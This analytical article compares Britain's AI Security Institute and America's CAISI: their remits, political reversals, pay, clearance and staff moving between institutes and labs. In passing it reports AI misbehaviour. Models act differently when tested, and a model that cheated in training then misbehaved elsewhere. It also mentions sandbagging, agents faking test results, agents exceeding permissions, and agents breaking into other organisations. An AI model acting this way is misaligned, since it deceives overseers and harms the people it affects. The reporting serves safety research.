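CAISI lists the six tasks in its remit on its website. Britain has published no comparable list, so the AISI column below combines Kyle's letter, the government's announcement and later instructions.

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | Named | Named |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Named | Named |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Named | Not named |
| Loss of control | Not among Kyle's examples, but in AISI's own plans | Not named |
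| Bias and freedom of speech | Excluded | Not named |
| Comparing American and foreign models | Not named | Named |
| Backdoors (hidden ways in) in adversaries' systems | Not named | Named |
| Technical standards | Since November 2026 | Named, for voluntary standards |
| Resisting foreign regulation | No | Named |

The American list of tasks has hardly changed since Lutnick announced it in June 2025. The only differences in the version that NIST was showing in late November 2026 are that "SI" replaces "AI" throughout, and two tasks refer to "NIST staff" instead of the Information Technology Laboratory, another part of NIST. CAISI still has to develop guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards, test models for threats to national security, and work with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies.

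Two phrases in the list matter a lot to a safety researcher. The first is that CAISI should focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". "Such as" leaves room for other risks, so the restrictive word is "demonstrable". In June 2025 a manager could fairly have said that loss of control was a theory and therefore outside CAISI's remit. That has been much harder to argue since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. But NIST didn't add loss of control to the examples, and an office of CAISI's size will usually put the three named risks ahead of an unnamed one.

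The other phrase asks CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Most evaluators will never have to do this themselves. But the British committee has proposed requiring developers to admit independent testers, which an American official might call burdensome, and CAISI's remit also includes making the United States dominant in international standards. AISI, meanwhile, has been drafting international standards for Burnham. A researcher at CAISI who thinks labs should face binding tests would work for an agency whose official job includes arguing against such rules abroad, though the word "unnecessary" leaves some room for a rule that CAISI's own evidence supports.

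### What AISI's staff work on

Kyle's announcement barely mentioned alignment, but AISI has since expanded its work on it. On 11 March 2025, less than a month after the Munich speech, the institute published its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control, and a research agenda followed in May. In April 2025 it awarded 20 recipients the "systemic AI safety" grants it had advertised in October 2024 at up to £200,000 each. The award announcement was titled "Strengthening AI resilience", though the funding had not changed.

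The largest addition is the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment researchers outside the institute. AISI announced the fund's first 60 projects on 19 February 2026, by which time new partners had brought the total to £27 million. The average grant would be £450,000 if these projects received all of it, and less if AISI has kept some back for later rounds. University academics can take the money without joining an institute or a lab, so the fund gives alignment researchers a third option.

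AISI's work on crime also grew. In December 2025 it set out how it would tackle AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. One day before the alignment grants, it announced a partnership with ElevenLabs, a synthetic-voice company, to study how voice systems affect security and society.

A job advert shows an institute's work more closely than a press release, because it describes what managers need someone to do. The AI Security Institute's advert for a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, which closed in June 2026, was for the Model Transparency team, which studies why models are becoming harder to oversee. A model may behave better than usual when it notices that it is being tested. Its written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, or a new design may leave less of its reasoning in readable form. The team's recent work includes the sandbagging games and an experiment with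 open-weight models, in which a model that learned to cheat on its training tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

The work in the advert is clearly different from ordinary national security work, and two of the tasks would also be hard to do at a lab. A new hire might compare how far overseers can rely on the written reasoning of different companies' models. AISI sees reasoning from several labs, whereas a lab employee normally sees only her own company's. The new hire might also review a lab's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, before the company decides whether to release the model.

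The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advert that closed on 30 September 2026, shows how alignment fits under the heading of security. Security work assumes an adversary, and the advert's phrase for those who might abuse AI systems, "bad actors or misaligned AI systems", includes the model itself. Most of the job is still about human attackers. The team has published on automated jailbreaks, on attackers who plant bad data in a model's training set, and on services that let customers train a company's model further, which can strip out its safeguards. One suggested project is a benchmark for spotting misuse that only shows up across many separate conversations.

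AISI's adverts and blog posts are evidence of what work it still does, but not of how much. It could have moved half its staff from alignment to fraud and published the same adverts and posts. But its total staff has more than tripled since May 2024, when it had just over 30 technical people, so it most likely added new teams and kept the old ones.

### What CAISI publishes

There is much less evidence about CAISI, and none that it has a research programme on loss of control. Its closest public work is on cheating and reward hacking by agents. Cheating on a test is a mild form of the larger problem, since a model that exploits a badly written scoring rule is already pursuing something other than what its designers wanted. An evaluator at CAISI could do useful work on this and describe all of it as making measurements accurate.

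A candidate who joins CAISI might not be able to publish her work. In August, members of Congress began to ask why CAISI's reports on how safely AI systems performed had stopped appearing. By 8 November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISI had stopped publishing its research. When an institute publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether its staff still carry out its mission, and a candidate has to rely on what she hears in the interview.

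### Cosmetic, protective, or a real loss

Some people who follow the institutes think only the names have changed. Others think the new names protect the old work from politicians who dislike the word "safety". Critics think the institutes have given up part of their purpose.

The super-intelligence title is cosmetic so far. The tasks and definition are the same, and the agency Mondaq quotes was updating its wording "as directed". CAISI's earlier change was substantive because it added duties to assess foreign competition and resist foreign regulation. AISI's was too, because a researcher who studied bias could no longer work on that subject there.

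That loss worried critics in February 2025. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned", and others saw the government pivoting from safety to national security. Their fears have only partly come true. AISI's work on alignment and loss of control has grown, and some of its research on society survived, including the study of persuasion and the work with Google DeepMind on wellbeing. But the critics were right about fairness. An algorithm that wrongly refuses people loans or benefits harms them without any attacker, and looking for such algorithms is no longer an institute's job.

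The protective explanation is harder to test. It predicts that official text will not mention loss of control while staff go on studying it, and AISI fits that prediction well. The same pattern could also arise without a plan in an ordinary department, where ministers write the speeches and scientists write the research agenda. No minister has said that the name was meant to protect the work. But Fortune noted that Kyle's language closely matched the warnings against too much caution that were then in fashion, and he spoke just after an international summit in Paris.

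If the name "security" was chosen to protect safety research from political opposition, that research depends on officials who know this. A later minister could read "security" literally and ask why taxpayers are funding research on emergent misalignment. In Britain that risk looks smaller than it did in 2025. Burnham has publicly quoted AISI's warning about control and given the institute a job because of it, so alignment research there no longer needs much political protection. In Washington, CAISI survived when the president revoked the order that created it, and it later signed agreements with three more labs. Dropping "safety" from its name may well have helped, but the change also left alignment out of its remit, so an employee who wants to work on alignment there has no text to cite when a manager objects.

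A candidate can check most of this before accepting an offer, and she would learn far more from doing so than from the institute's name. She can ask to see the team's current project list and find out which projects began in the past year, who chose them, and whether permission to publish the team's last paper took weeks or months.

### How products steer a lab's safety research

In its job adverts, AISI promises "freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure". This is recruiting copy, but the difference is real, because a lab sells models and its safety research competes for staff and computing power with work that makes the models sell.

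A lab's commercial interests sometimes align with safety. A coding agent that fakes its test results is both unsafe and useless to the customer, so a lab has good reason to fund research on reward hacking. It also has good reason to fund work on jailbreaks that would embarrass the company and on agents that exceed their permissions, the fault that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from being released to the public. A lab researcher working on these problems can expect money, data, and supportive colleagues, and will probably get further than someone at AISI, who must work from outside the lab or on weaker models.

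A lab's commercial interest conflicts with safety when acting on a safety finding would make the product slower, more expensive or less appealing. Suppose a new design lets a model think in internal numbers instead of written sentences, which halves the cost of its answers. A lab's safety team may find that overseers can no longer tell what the model is planning, but to act on this the company would have to give up the saving while its competitors kept it. The Model Transparency team at AISI can publish a comparison of several labs' models without hurting its employer's revenue, which also gives each company some assurance that its rivals face the same scrutiny. A chatbot that lonely users grow attached to raises a similar conflict, because attachment is good for subscriptions.

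OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-known case of researchers seeing their lab's priorities change. OpenAI set the team up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, wrote as he left that safety had taken a back seat to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI moved the remaining staff to other groups and said that safety remained central. One case doesn't establish how labs generally behave, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have kept alignment teams throughout. But OpenAI had no public remit to amend, there was no select committee to write to, and a company can dissolve any of its teams in a week.

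Ministers steer AISI too. They asked for work on fraud and child abuse images because voters care about these, and with a fixed number of engineers, that work leaves fewer people to study deception in language models. This pressure is weaker than a product deadline in one respect, since no minister earns more when a safety finding stays unwritten. It is stronger in another, since a minister may end a line of work because of its name, while a lab's executives usually understand the research they are cutting.

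## Exposure to political reversal

Political reversal is a government decision to abolish an institute, cut its funding, dismiss its staff or head, move it to another department, or order it to change or stop some of its work. AISI and CAISI have each faced some of these decisions since 2023, and both still exist.

| Form | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Abolition | No, though its parent department closed in July 2026 | No, though the president revoked the order behind it in January 2025 |
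| Loss of money | No, its funding has grown | No, its funding has stayed at about $10 million a year |
| Dismissal of staff or heads | None known | Cuts at NIST in 2025, and a director reportedly forced out in 2026 |
| Transfer | To the Cabinet Office, July 2026 | Staff reporting to the White House by November 2026 |
| Orders that limit the work | No work on bias, February 2025 | No public reports on models, June 2026 |

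The order of June 2026 was more serious than the decision to rule out bias as a subject for AISI. The order took away CAISI's main way of telling the public what it finds, whereas AISI had barely begun to study bias.

### Washington since January 2025

The American institute was little more than a year old when the government changed. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, and Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, resigned after the inauguration, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair*. Kelly had also chaired the international network of institutes, and that position stayed vacant until July 2025, when the members elected Oliver Ilott, then the director of AISI.

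In February 2025, American news outlets reported that NIST was about to dismiss roughly 500 probationary employees, recent hires whom a federal agency can dismiss with little procedure. NIST ended up dismissing around 70, in early March. Most of the institute's staff were recent hires because it was so new, and it is unclear how many of them left that spring.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, as director of CAISI. Axios reported that he was pushed out after four days, and the department appointed Chris Fall instead. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. According to the Washington Post, as relayed in MeriTalk's *CAISI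 Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the White House had Burns removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic.

The Post's explanation fits other events that spring. On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security. They told every federal agency to stop using its products permanently and barred defence contractors from any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic sued. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out these facts and describes the government's record of its reasons as "slim". The Commerce official's statement doesn't contradict the Post, since it leaves open why the department changed direction.

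If the Post is right, the White House removed the head of a technical institute because of the experience that qualified him for the job. There is no evidence that it has treated junior staff the same way. Still, Anthropic's quarrel with the president might count against a researcher who leaves the company for CAISI.

Chris Fall led CAISI for about three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department confirmed his resignation in July and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *US AI Safety Agency Head Chris Fall Resigns After Three Months*. An acting head who also runs NIST has less time to negotiate with labs or argue with the White House about what CAISI may publish.

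The officials above CAISI were changing too. David Sacks, the president's main adviser on AI, had moved to an advisory council earlier in the year, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan planned to leave by the end of June, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Among those who remained, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had clashed with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and CAISI's work depended on which of them prevailed.

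### New duties and a lower rank

CAISI's duties grew while its leadership was changing. The May 2026 agreements gave it models from three more companies to evaluate, and Fall said they would help "scale our work in the public interest", according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

Within weeks the White House gave related work to other departments. Trump's June executive order directed the secretaries of the Treasury, Homeland Security and War to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework for early government access, according to a congressional hearing transcribed in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. That description does not mention the commerce secretary, whose department houses CAISI.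 Officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, called for CAISI to resume publishing, citing its role in finding weaknesses in Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He addressed his letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, which suggests he thought the decision lay with the White House. In August Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wrote to the commerce secretary about CAISI's lack of a permanent head and its silence on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). CAISI's right to publish therefore does have support in Congress, but much of that support concerns China, so a researcher who wants to publish on the faults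 of American models can count on less of it.

On 24 November CAISI did publish draft guidance for public comment. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) covers how to measure "uplift", meaning how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it. The guidance concerns methods, so it is compatible with a continued ban on reporting results for particular models.

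The companies that signed Trump's voluntary AI accord of 29 September agreed to work with "independent auditors", and on 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with the industry. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, and neither the accord nor the force has an announced role for CAISI.

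CAISI's staff now seem to report to the White House. CNA reported by 12 October that officials from the agency would move there, and by 8 November ABC News was describing its staff as reporting there. The move could give them more influence, since people who work for the White House can brief the officials who make decisions. It could also end CAISI as a separate institution. People trust NIST's measurements partly because NIST is far from politics, and the White House that now directs these staff is the one that stopped their reports. NIST still issued the November guidance as CAISI's work, so the institute has not formally left. But the end of CAISI as a separate institution looks more likely than a gain in influence, and a candidate should ask who would sign off her work.

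### London under three prime ministers

AISI has operated under Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, and two Labour prime ministers, Keir Starmer from July 2024 and Andy Burnham from July 2026. Only the first handover followed a general election, because Labour replaced Starmer with Burnham in the middle of a parliament.

Starmer's and Burnham's governments each quickly cancelled technology plans made by their predecessors. In August 2024 Starmer's ministers shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects announced by the Conservatives, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that Burnham dropped Starmer's digital identity scheme in his first week and put the money towards a tax cut on electricity bills. A British government can therefore end a programme within days, though both governments chose to spare AISI.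 The institute received £240 million from the government in 2025, Mint's *AI oversight* reports, and ministers promised it another £120 million in October 2026.

The promise to give the institute legal standing has fared worse. After the 2024 election, the UK government said it would place binding requirements on the few companies developing the most powerful models and "strengthen the role of the AI Safety Institute". A statement on the UK Parliament website repeated this in early 2025. There was still no such law by December 2026, because ministers kept postponing the bill, which they could do without announcing a reversal.

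The biggest upheaval came in July 2026, when Burnham broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had housed AISI since the institute was founded. The government moved AISI and responsibility for AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, and created an AI taskforce in a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, warned that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations, and that the former government adviser Matt Clifford called the decision "a big mistake". The Institute for Government, a think tank, estimates that a new department initially costs £15 million or more, with a larger loss from reduced productivity.

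However, Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the same think tank, told Ball that the old department had suffered from low morale and "perpetual restructuring". The move also brought AISI closer to the prime minister, who by November was quoting its warnings to MPs. It is hard to tell whether staff left, as Hogarth feared they would. In October Narayan spoke of "over a hundred" technical experts, a figure too imprecise to rule out the loss of a dozen people.

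The break-up has complicated AISI's legal position. DSIT proposed the cyber bill, but the culture department now sponsors it, according to Mondaq, so the ministers who would have to put AISI into the bill are no longer the ones who run AISI. On 30 November, the institute's web page for its letter to Burnham still placed it in the abolished department.

AISI has had three directors in three years, but the first two departures look like ordinary career moves. Ilott, the first director, was promoted in August 2025 to run AI policy at DSIT, and his official page, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, lists AISI among his responsibilities. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that autumn that Adam Beaumont had succeeded him, just after a reshuffle replaced the ministers above the institute. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026. Henry de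 Zoete then became director and Nate Burnikell chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

De Zoete's career contrasts with what happened to Burns. He advised a Conservative education secretary, was digital director of the Vote Leave campaign in the Brexit referendum, and was close to leading figures in the last Conservative governments (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). He was also Sunak's adviser on AI and led the work to set up the institute (Oxford Martin School, *Henry de Zoete*). A Labour government hired him as a part-time adviser in March 2026, and he was running AISI five months later.

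Burnikell has been involved even longer. His official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, describes him as head of safety in the 2023 taskforce that AISI grew out of, and later as the deputy director who set its research strategy. After the most disruptive reorganisation in AISI's history, two people who had been there at the start took charge of its research.

### Why AISI grew

Good work that ministers noticed explains only part of AISI's growth. It accounts for some of AISI's standing in 2026, after the Mythos evaluation, but not for the £240 million of 2025, which came before AISI's best-known results.

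Party politics explains more of the difference between the British and American institutes. Sunak founded the British one and Labour promised to strengthen it before it had produced much, so neither large party had a reason to treat it as the other's project. Starmer also made AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, his AI adviser, and she was to split her time between the institute and Downing Street (*Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*, 2025). The American institute came out of an executive order that Trump had campaigned against.

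National interest probably matters most. Britain is not home to any major AI developer, according to The Indian Express, though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. AISI is one of the few ways British ministers can influence foreign AI companies. An American president who wants American companies to beat China's has other ways to influence them, and may see an independent tester mainly as a source of delay or embarrassment. This would explain why the White House kept CAISI's staff but restricted what they could tell the public.

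None of these explanations guarantees AISI's future. No British government has yet been hostile to it, so its record only shows how it fares under prime ministers who were friendly or, like Burnham in his first months, mostly indifferent. The next general election is due by August 2029. A party that campaigned against regulating AI might regard the institute much as Trump regarded its American counterpart, CAISI. AISI would by then have six years of results to cite in its defence, while CAISI had hardly any when it survived its own hostile change of government.

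### Whether a minister could simply close it

The institutes in both countries are exposed to political reversal. In the UK, no act of Parliament created AISI, and prime ministers can reorganise departments on their own authority, which is why Burnham could break up DSIT without a vote on whether it should exist. A minister could close AISI by announcing it, moving some staff elsewhere and paying the others to leave. MPs could protest and a select committee could demand an explanation, but neither could block the decision.

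Parliament can make it harder for ministers to close a public body. The 2022 act that founded the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science, prevents ministers from dissolving the agency for its first ten years. Lord Tarassenko's proposals would have given AISI weaker protection. One amendment, in a paper published by UK Parliament, would have written "the Artificial Intelligence Security Institute when carrying out the duties" into the cyber bill. Ministers could still have cut the institute's funding, but to close it they would have had to explain who would perform its duties.

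CAISI has no founding statute either. After Trump revoked Biden's order, nothing required the commerce secretary to keep the institute, and NIST says the department "re-established" it in June 2025. In 2024 a House committee approved a bill to establish such a centre by law, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. The bill evidently went no further, since Obernolte is still trying to write CAISI into law.

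A statute would protect a researcher less than it seems to. A 1998 law recognised USAID, the American foreign aid agency, as an independent body, but the Trump administration still dismantled it in 2025 by stopping its payments and dismissing its staff. Most reversals don't involve abolition, and a law that only established CAISI would not have saved Burns's job, kept the reports coming or stopped the White House from borrowing the staff.

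Specific protections would help more. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official forecasts for the economy and public finances, has a legal duty to publish them, and the chancellor can't dismiss its senior members without the consent of a Commons committee. Rules like these would address what happened to CAISI in 2026. For anyone following Obernolte's bill, or a future British one, a right to publish and limits on removing the director matter more than whether the institute gets its own clause.

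### The same test applied to labs

A company can do nearly everything to its safety staff that a government can do to an institute. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024. That October, when Miles Brundage left, it also broke up the AGI Readiness team he led, which had advised the company on how prepared it and the world were for much more capable AI. Meta had split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to product work. A lab can also give a team too little computing power, as Superalignment's leader said OpenAI had done, or dismiss individuals, as OpenAI did with three people in the autumn of 2026.

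A lab can also reverse its own rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause if a model became dangerous before adequate safeguards were ready. For some researchers, this was a reason to work there. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

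The change has a respectable argument behind it. If one careful company stops while its rivals continue, less careful companies will build the most capable models, and the world may be no safer. The argument would be more convincing if the pledge had always included the exception. Instead, Anthropic made an unconditional promise when it was easy to make, then added the exception when the promise might have become hard to keep. The new condition is also hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic itself will usually judge how large its lead is.

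Anthropic still paused some work after dropping the pledge. In the summer it halted some evaluations and training after its models had broken into other organisations, and on 30 November Amodei said the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, the Associated Press reported. The delay is stronger evidence of caution than the old pledge was, because it gave several close rivals time to catch up. But the delay was the executives' choice, and a safety researcher who objected to the next launch could no longer point to a rule that required the company to wait.

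Labs are also exposed to governments. In 2026, Anthropic would have been a poor choice for people who join a lab partly to get away from politics. Besides the dispute with the Pentagon, the company faced export controls in June that expressly covered foreigners on its staff in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the controls led the company to take the affected models offline entirely.

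Labs face commercial pressure from investors, customers and competitors that has no close equivalent at an institute. This pressure is also more constant than political pressure, because competitors release models all year, while a minister may forget about AISI for months. Each release gives a lab's executives another reason to shorten the safety team's tests.

### Elections and undated decisions

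Most election dates are known in advance. Americans will elect their next president in November 2028, and the winner will take office the following January. A researcher joining CAISI can plan around those dates, for example by finishing a project before the handover. A company, by contrast, can dissolve a team at any time, and its members may not find out until that day.

Events in 2026 weaken this contrast. Burns lost his post, CAISI lost its freedom to publish and AISI lost its department in a year when neither country held a general election for its national leader. Only the events of early 2025 in Washington followed an election. A researcher who expects political risk only around elections would therefore misjudge it.

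Government decisions are easier to see and contest than a lab's. When CAISI stopped publishing, a senator and a congressman wrote to officials by name and released their letters. Burnham's reorganisation came with a public fact sheet, and Hogarth could criticise it while still chairing the institute. A lab researcher whose team loses half its computing power has nobody comparable to write to, and her contract may forbid her to complain publicly. She may also find it hard to prove that anything changed, since labs rarely publish what they have promised a team.

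Lab staff have more employers to choose from than institute staff. If OpenAI closes a team, its members can apply to Anthropic or Google DeepMind and carry on with similar work, though they may have to leave their code and data behind. If ministers close AISI, Britain has no second institute for its staff to join, and most of them could not move to CAISI because it hires only Americans.

The risk of political reversal matters more for longer projects. If, for illustration, the chance of a reversal serious enough to end a project were 5 percent a year at AISI and 25 percent a year at CAISI, a three-year project would have about an 86 percent chance of surviving at AISI and a 42 percent chance at CAISI. A three-month evaluation would nearly always finish at either institute. Outsiders can't reliably estimate the equivalent risk for a safety team at a frontier lab, and it probably varies more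 between companies than between the two governments.

Researchers at an institute can also protect their work from political changes by making it public. AISI released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, as open source in 2024, so anyone can keep using and improving it even if the institute closes. The same applies to published methods and datasets. Unpublished results on a closed model don't have this protection, which is one more reason for researchers to ask, before joining an institute, who decides what its staff may publish and whether that person has changed in the past year.

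## Recruitment from the labs and movement back

Institutes compete with labs both to hire researchers and to keep them. They can't match the labs' pay, so they depend on people who want something a lab doesn't offer.

### Pay

Staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), The Star reported in May 2026, though few candidates should expect that much. Its red-team advert, which closed in September, lists five levels. The last column of the table below applies the advertised pension rate to the base salary.

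| Level | Salary | Base salary within it | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | about £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | about £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | about £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | about £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | about £21,600 |

The Model Transparency team, which advertised in June, expected to hire at level 4 and to offer level 5 only to exceptional candidates, so most hires would start on £85,000 to £95,000.

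AISI contributes 28.97 percent of base salary only to employees' pensions. The rest of the salary, between two fifths and a half of the total, is a "technical allowance". At level 4, the contribution comes to about 15 percent of the whole salary. Base salaries were lower in AISI's June advert and allowances were higher by the same amount, so new recruits in September got a slightly larger pension contribution but no more pay.

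Most American federal employees can't earn a salary above about $197,000 in 2026. But *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) lists two other ways to work with CAISI, as a guest researcher or through a non-profit. Guest researchers usually stay on the payroll of their home institution, so a university or charity could pay them more than the government can.

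The best-documented salary for lab safety staff is for a single senior post, OpenAI's "head of preparedness", which was advertised in December 2025 with base pay of up to $555,000, nearly three times AISI's ceiling. Dylan Scandinaro got the job two months later (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). Most safety researchers at labs presumably have lower salaries, but they also receive shares in the company. California requires most employers to include a salary range in job adverts but not the value of any shares, so candidates have to ask about the shares.

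According to The Star, many AISI staff gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and in May 2026 The Star put its likely value at $900 billion. A $50,000 holding at the start of 2023 could have grown to as much as $11 million by then, before dilution from new shares.

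Nobody joining Anthropic now can expect the same. Another rise of that size would make the company worth about $200 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. In hindsight, researchers who chose AISI in 2023 therefore probably gave up far more than those who choose it in late 2026 will. The salary gap is still large enough to matter to anyone with a family or a London mortgage.

### Nationality, clearance and time to hire

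AISI's job adverts encourage people to apply even if they don't meet the civil service's standard nationality requirements. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, is an American who joined after Harvard. CAISI hires only US citizens.

Every recruit to the AI Security Institute (AISI) needs a criminal record check and a basic identity and background check before starting. The institute also strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorist check, for which the British government normally expects three years' residence in the country. Some jobs require more. AISI's July 2026 advert *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* made the appointment conditional on "SC" clearance, which normally calls for five years' residence. A researcher who moves from San Francisco could probably get a research post under the ordinary rules but might be ineligible for a more sensitive one for years.

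AISI's hiring process can have six stages, including a technical assessment, a research interview and a final interview with senior leaders, but AISI doesn't state in its adverts how long the process takes. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser on AI risk at the institute, discusses slow clearance, rigid promotion and quicker ways for governments to hire. Anyone with a lab offer that expires in two weeks may want to tell AISI early.

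There may also be few posts to apply for. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute had eight listings on its jobs page, and at least four only invited expressions of interest. The money the government promised that month may change this.

Location affects the choice too. AISI's main office is in London, and the Model Transparency job requires three days a week in person. CAISI has offices in Washington and downtown San Francisco, so an American at OpenAI could join it without moving.

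### Computing and publishing

AISI promises its researchers "ample compute", which CAISI's budget could hardly cover. Labs have far more compute in total, but their safety staff may struggle to get it, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did. A candidate may want to ask how much compute her prospective team used last year.

AISI also advertises opportunities to publish and pays for conferences, while CAISI's freedom to publish has been in doubt since June.

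### Shares and later jobs

British civil servants have to declare any shares whose value their official work could affect, and their department can tell them to sell. American law is stricter, making it a crime for federal employees to work on a matter in which they have a financial interest unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. Someone who still owned Anthropic shares therefore could not normally evaluate Claude for CAISI. If the government requires employees to sell, it can let them defer the capital gains tax.

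Recruits can't always sell their shares immediately, because shareholders in a private company often need its permission. A recruit from a lab might therefore have to stay away from that lab's models for some time, although they may be the models she understands best.

Britain and the United States also restrict what former officials can do next. Under Britain's business appointment rules, civil servants need permission for some outside jobs for up to two years after leaving. For junior staff, the requirement mainly applies if they have dealt with the new employer officially or seen sensitive information about its competitors. Many AISI evaluators meet both conditions. The department can approve the move, forbid the person to lobby the government, or impose a waiting period. Critics have long complained that nobody enforces the rules properly.

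The rules allow some moves to the labs. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI, took advisory posts at Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025, on condition that he not lobby the government for them until two years after leaving office.

American law restricts what a former official does for a new employer more than whom she works for. An evaluator could join OpenAI immediately after leaving CAISI, but she could probably never argue OpenAI's side to the government about an agreement she had personally helped run.

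### Named moves

The people in this table have worked, or were about to work, on both sides.

| Person | Before | At the institute | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI, then Google DeepMind | Chief scientist of AISI, joined 2024 | Starting a non-profit for alignment research |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | Chief technology officer of AISI, joined 2023 | Part-time vice-chair of AISI, with a fellowship at Stanford |
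| Chris Summerfield | Google DeepMind and Oxford | Research director of AISI | No departure announced |
| Tomek Korbak | Anthropic | Researcher at AISI | OpenAI, which dismissed him in autumn 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, then a non-profit he founded | Head of AI safety at the American institute, from 2024 | Unclear |
| Elizabeth Kelly | The White House | First director of the American institute | Anthropic, from 2025 |
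| Collin Burns | OpenAI and Anthropic | Director of CAISI for four days in April 2026 | Unclear |

Irving has explained his move in the most detail. He had led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. In a 2024 Time profile, he said that even labs that want to put safety ahead of economic pressure "are not in a position where that's easy to do". Alignment research was progressing much more slowly than the models, so he decided to work on coordination between labs and governments instead. In *Why I joined AISI*, he calls coordination under-resourced and notes that people who ask about his decision are often considering a similar move.

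His reason appeals to researchers who think the main problem is that labs can't slow down alone, but much less to those who think it is technical and that they could solve part of it with enough computing power and access to a frontier model.

Irving was not the only recruit from a lab. In July 2025 the minister Feryal Clark told Parliament that AISI had drawn talent from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Hansard, and the institute's adverts mention the same three companies. Neither the minister nor the adverts give numbers. AISI's roughly 100 staff in May 2026 also included people from universities and the intelligence agencies, so it could have employed a few former DeepMind staff or a few dozen.

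Early responsibility may be the best thing AISI offers younger researchers. Davies was 25 in May 2026 and already ran the red team. The Model Transparency advert lists blog posts as acceptable evidence of good work, while the red team asks for peer-reviewed papers but treats its criteria as examples. A researcher of the same age at a large lab might learn more about training models but would be less likely to lead a team.

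### Departures from AISI

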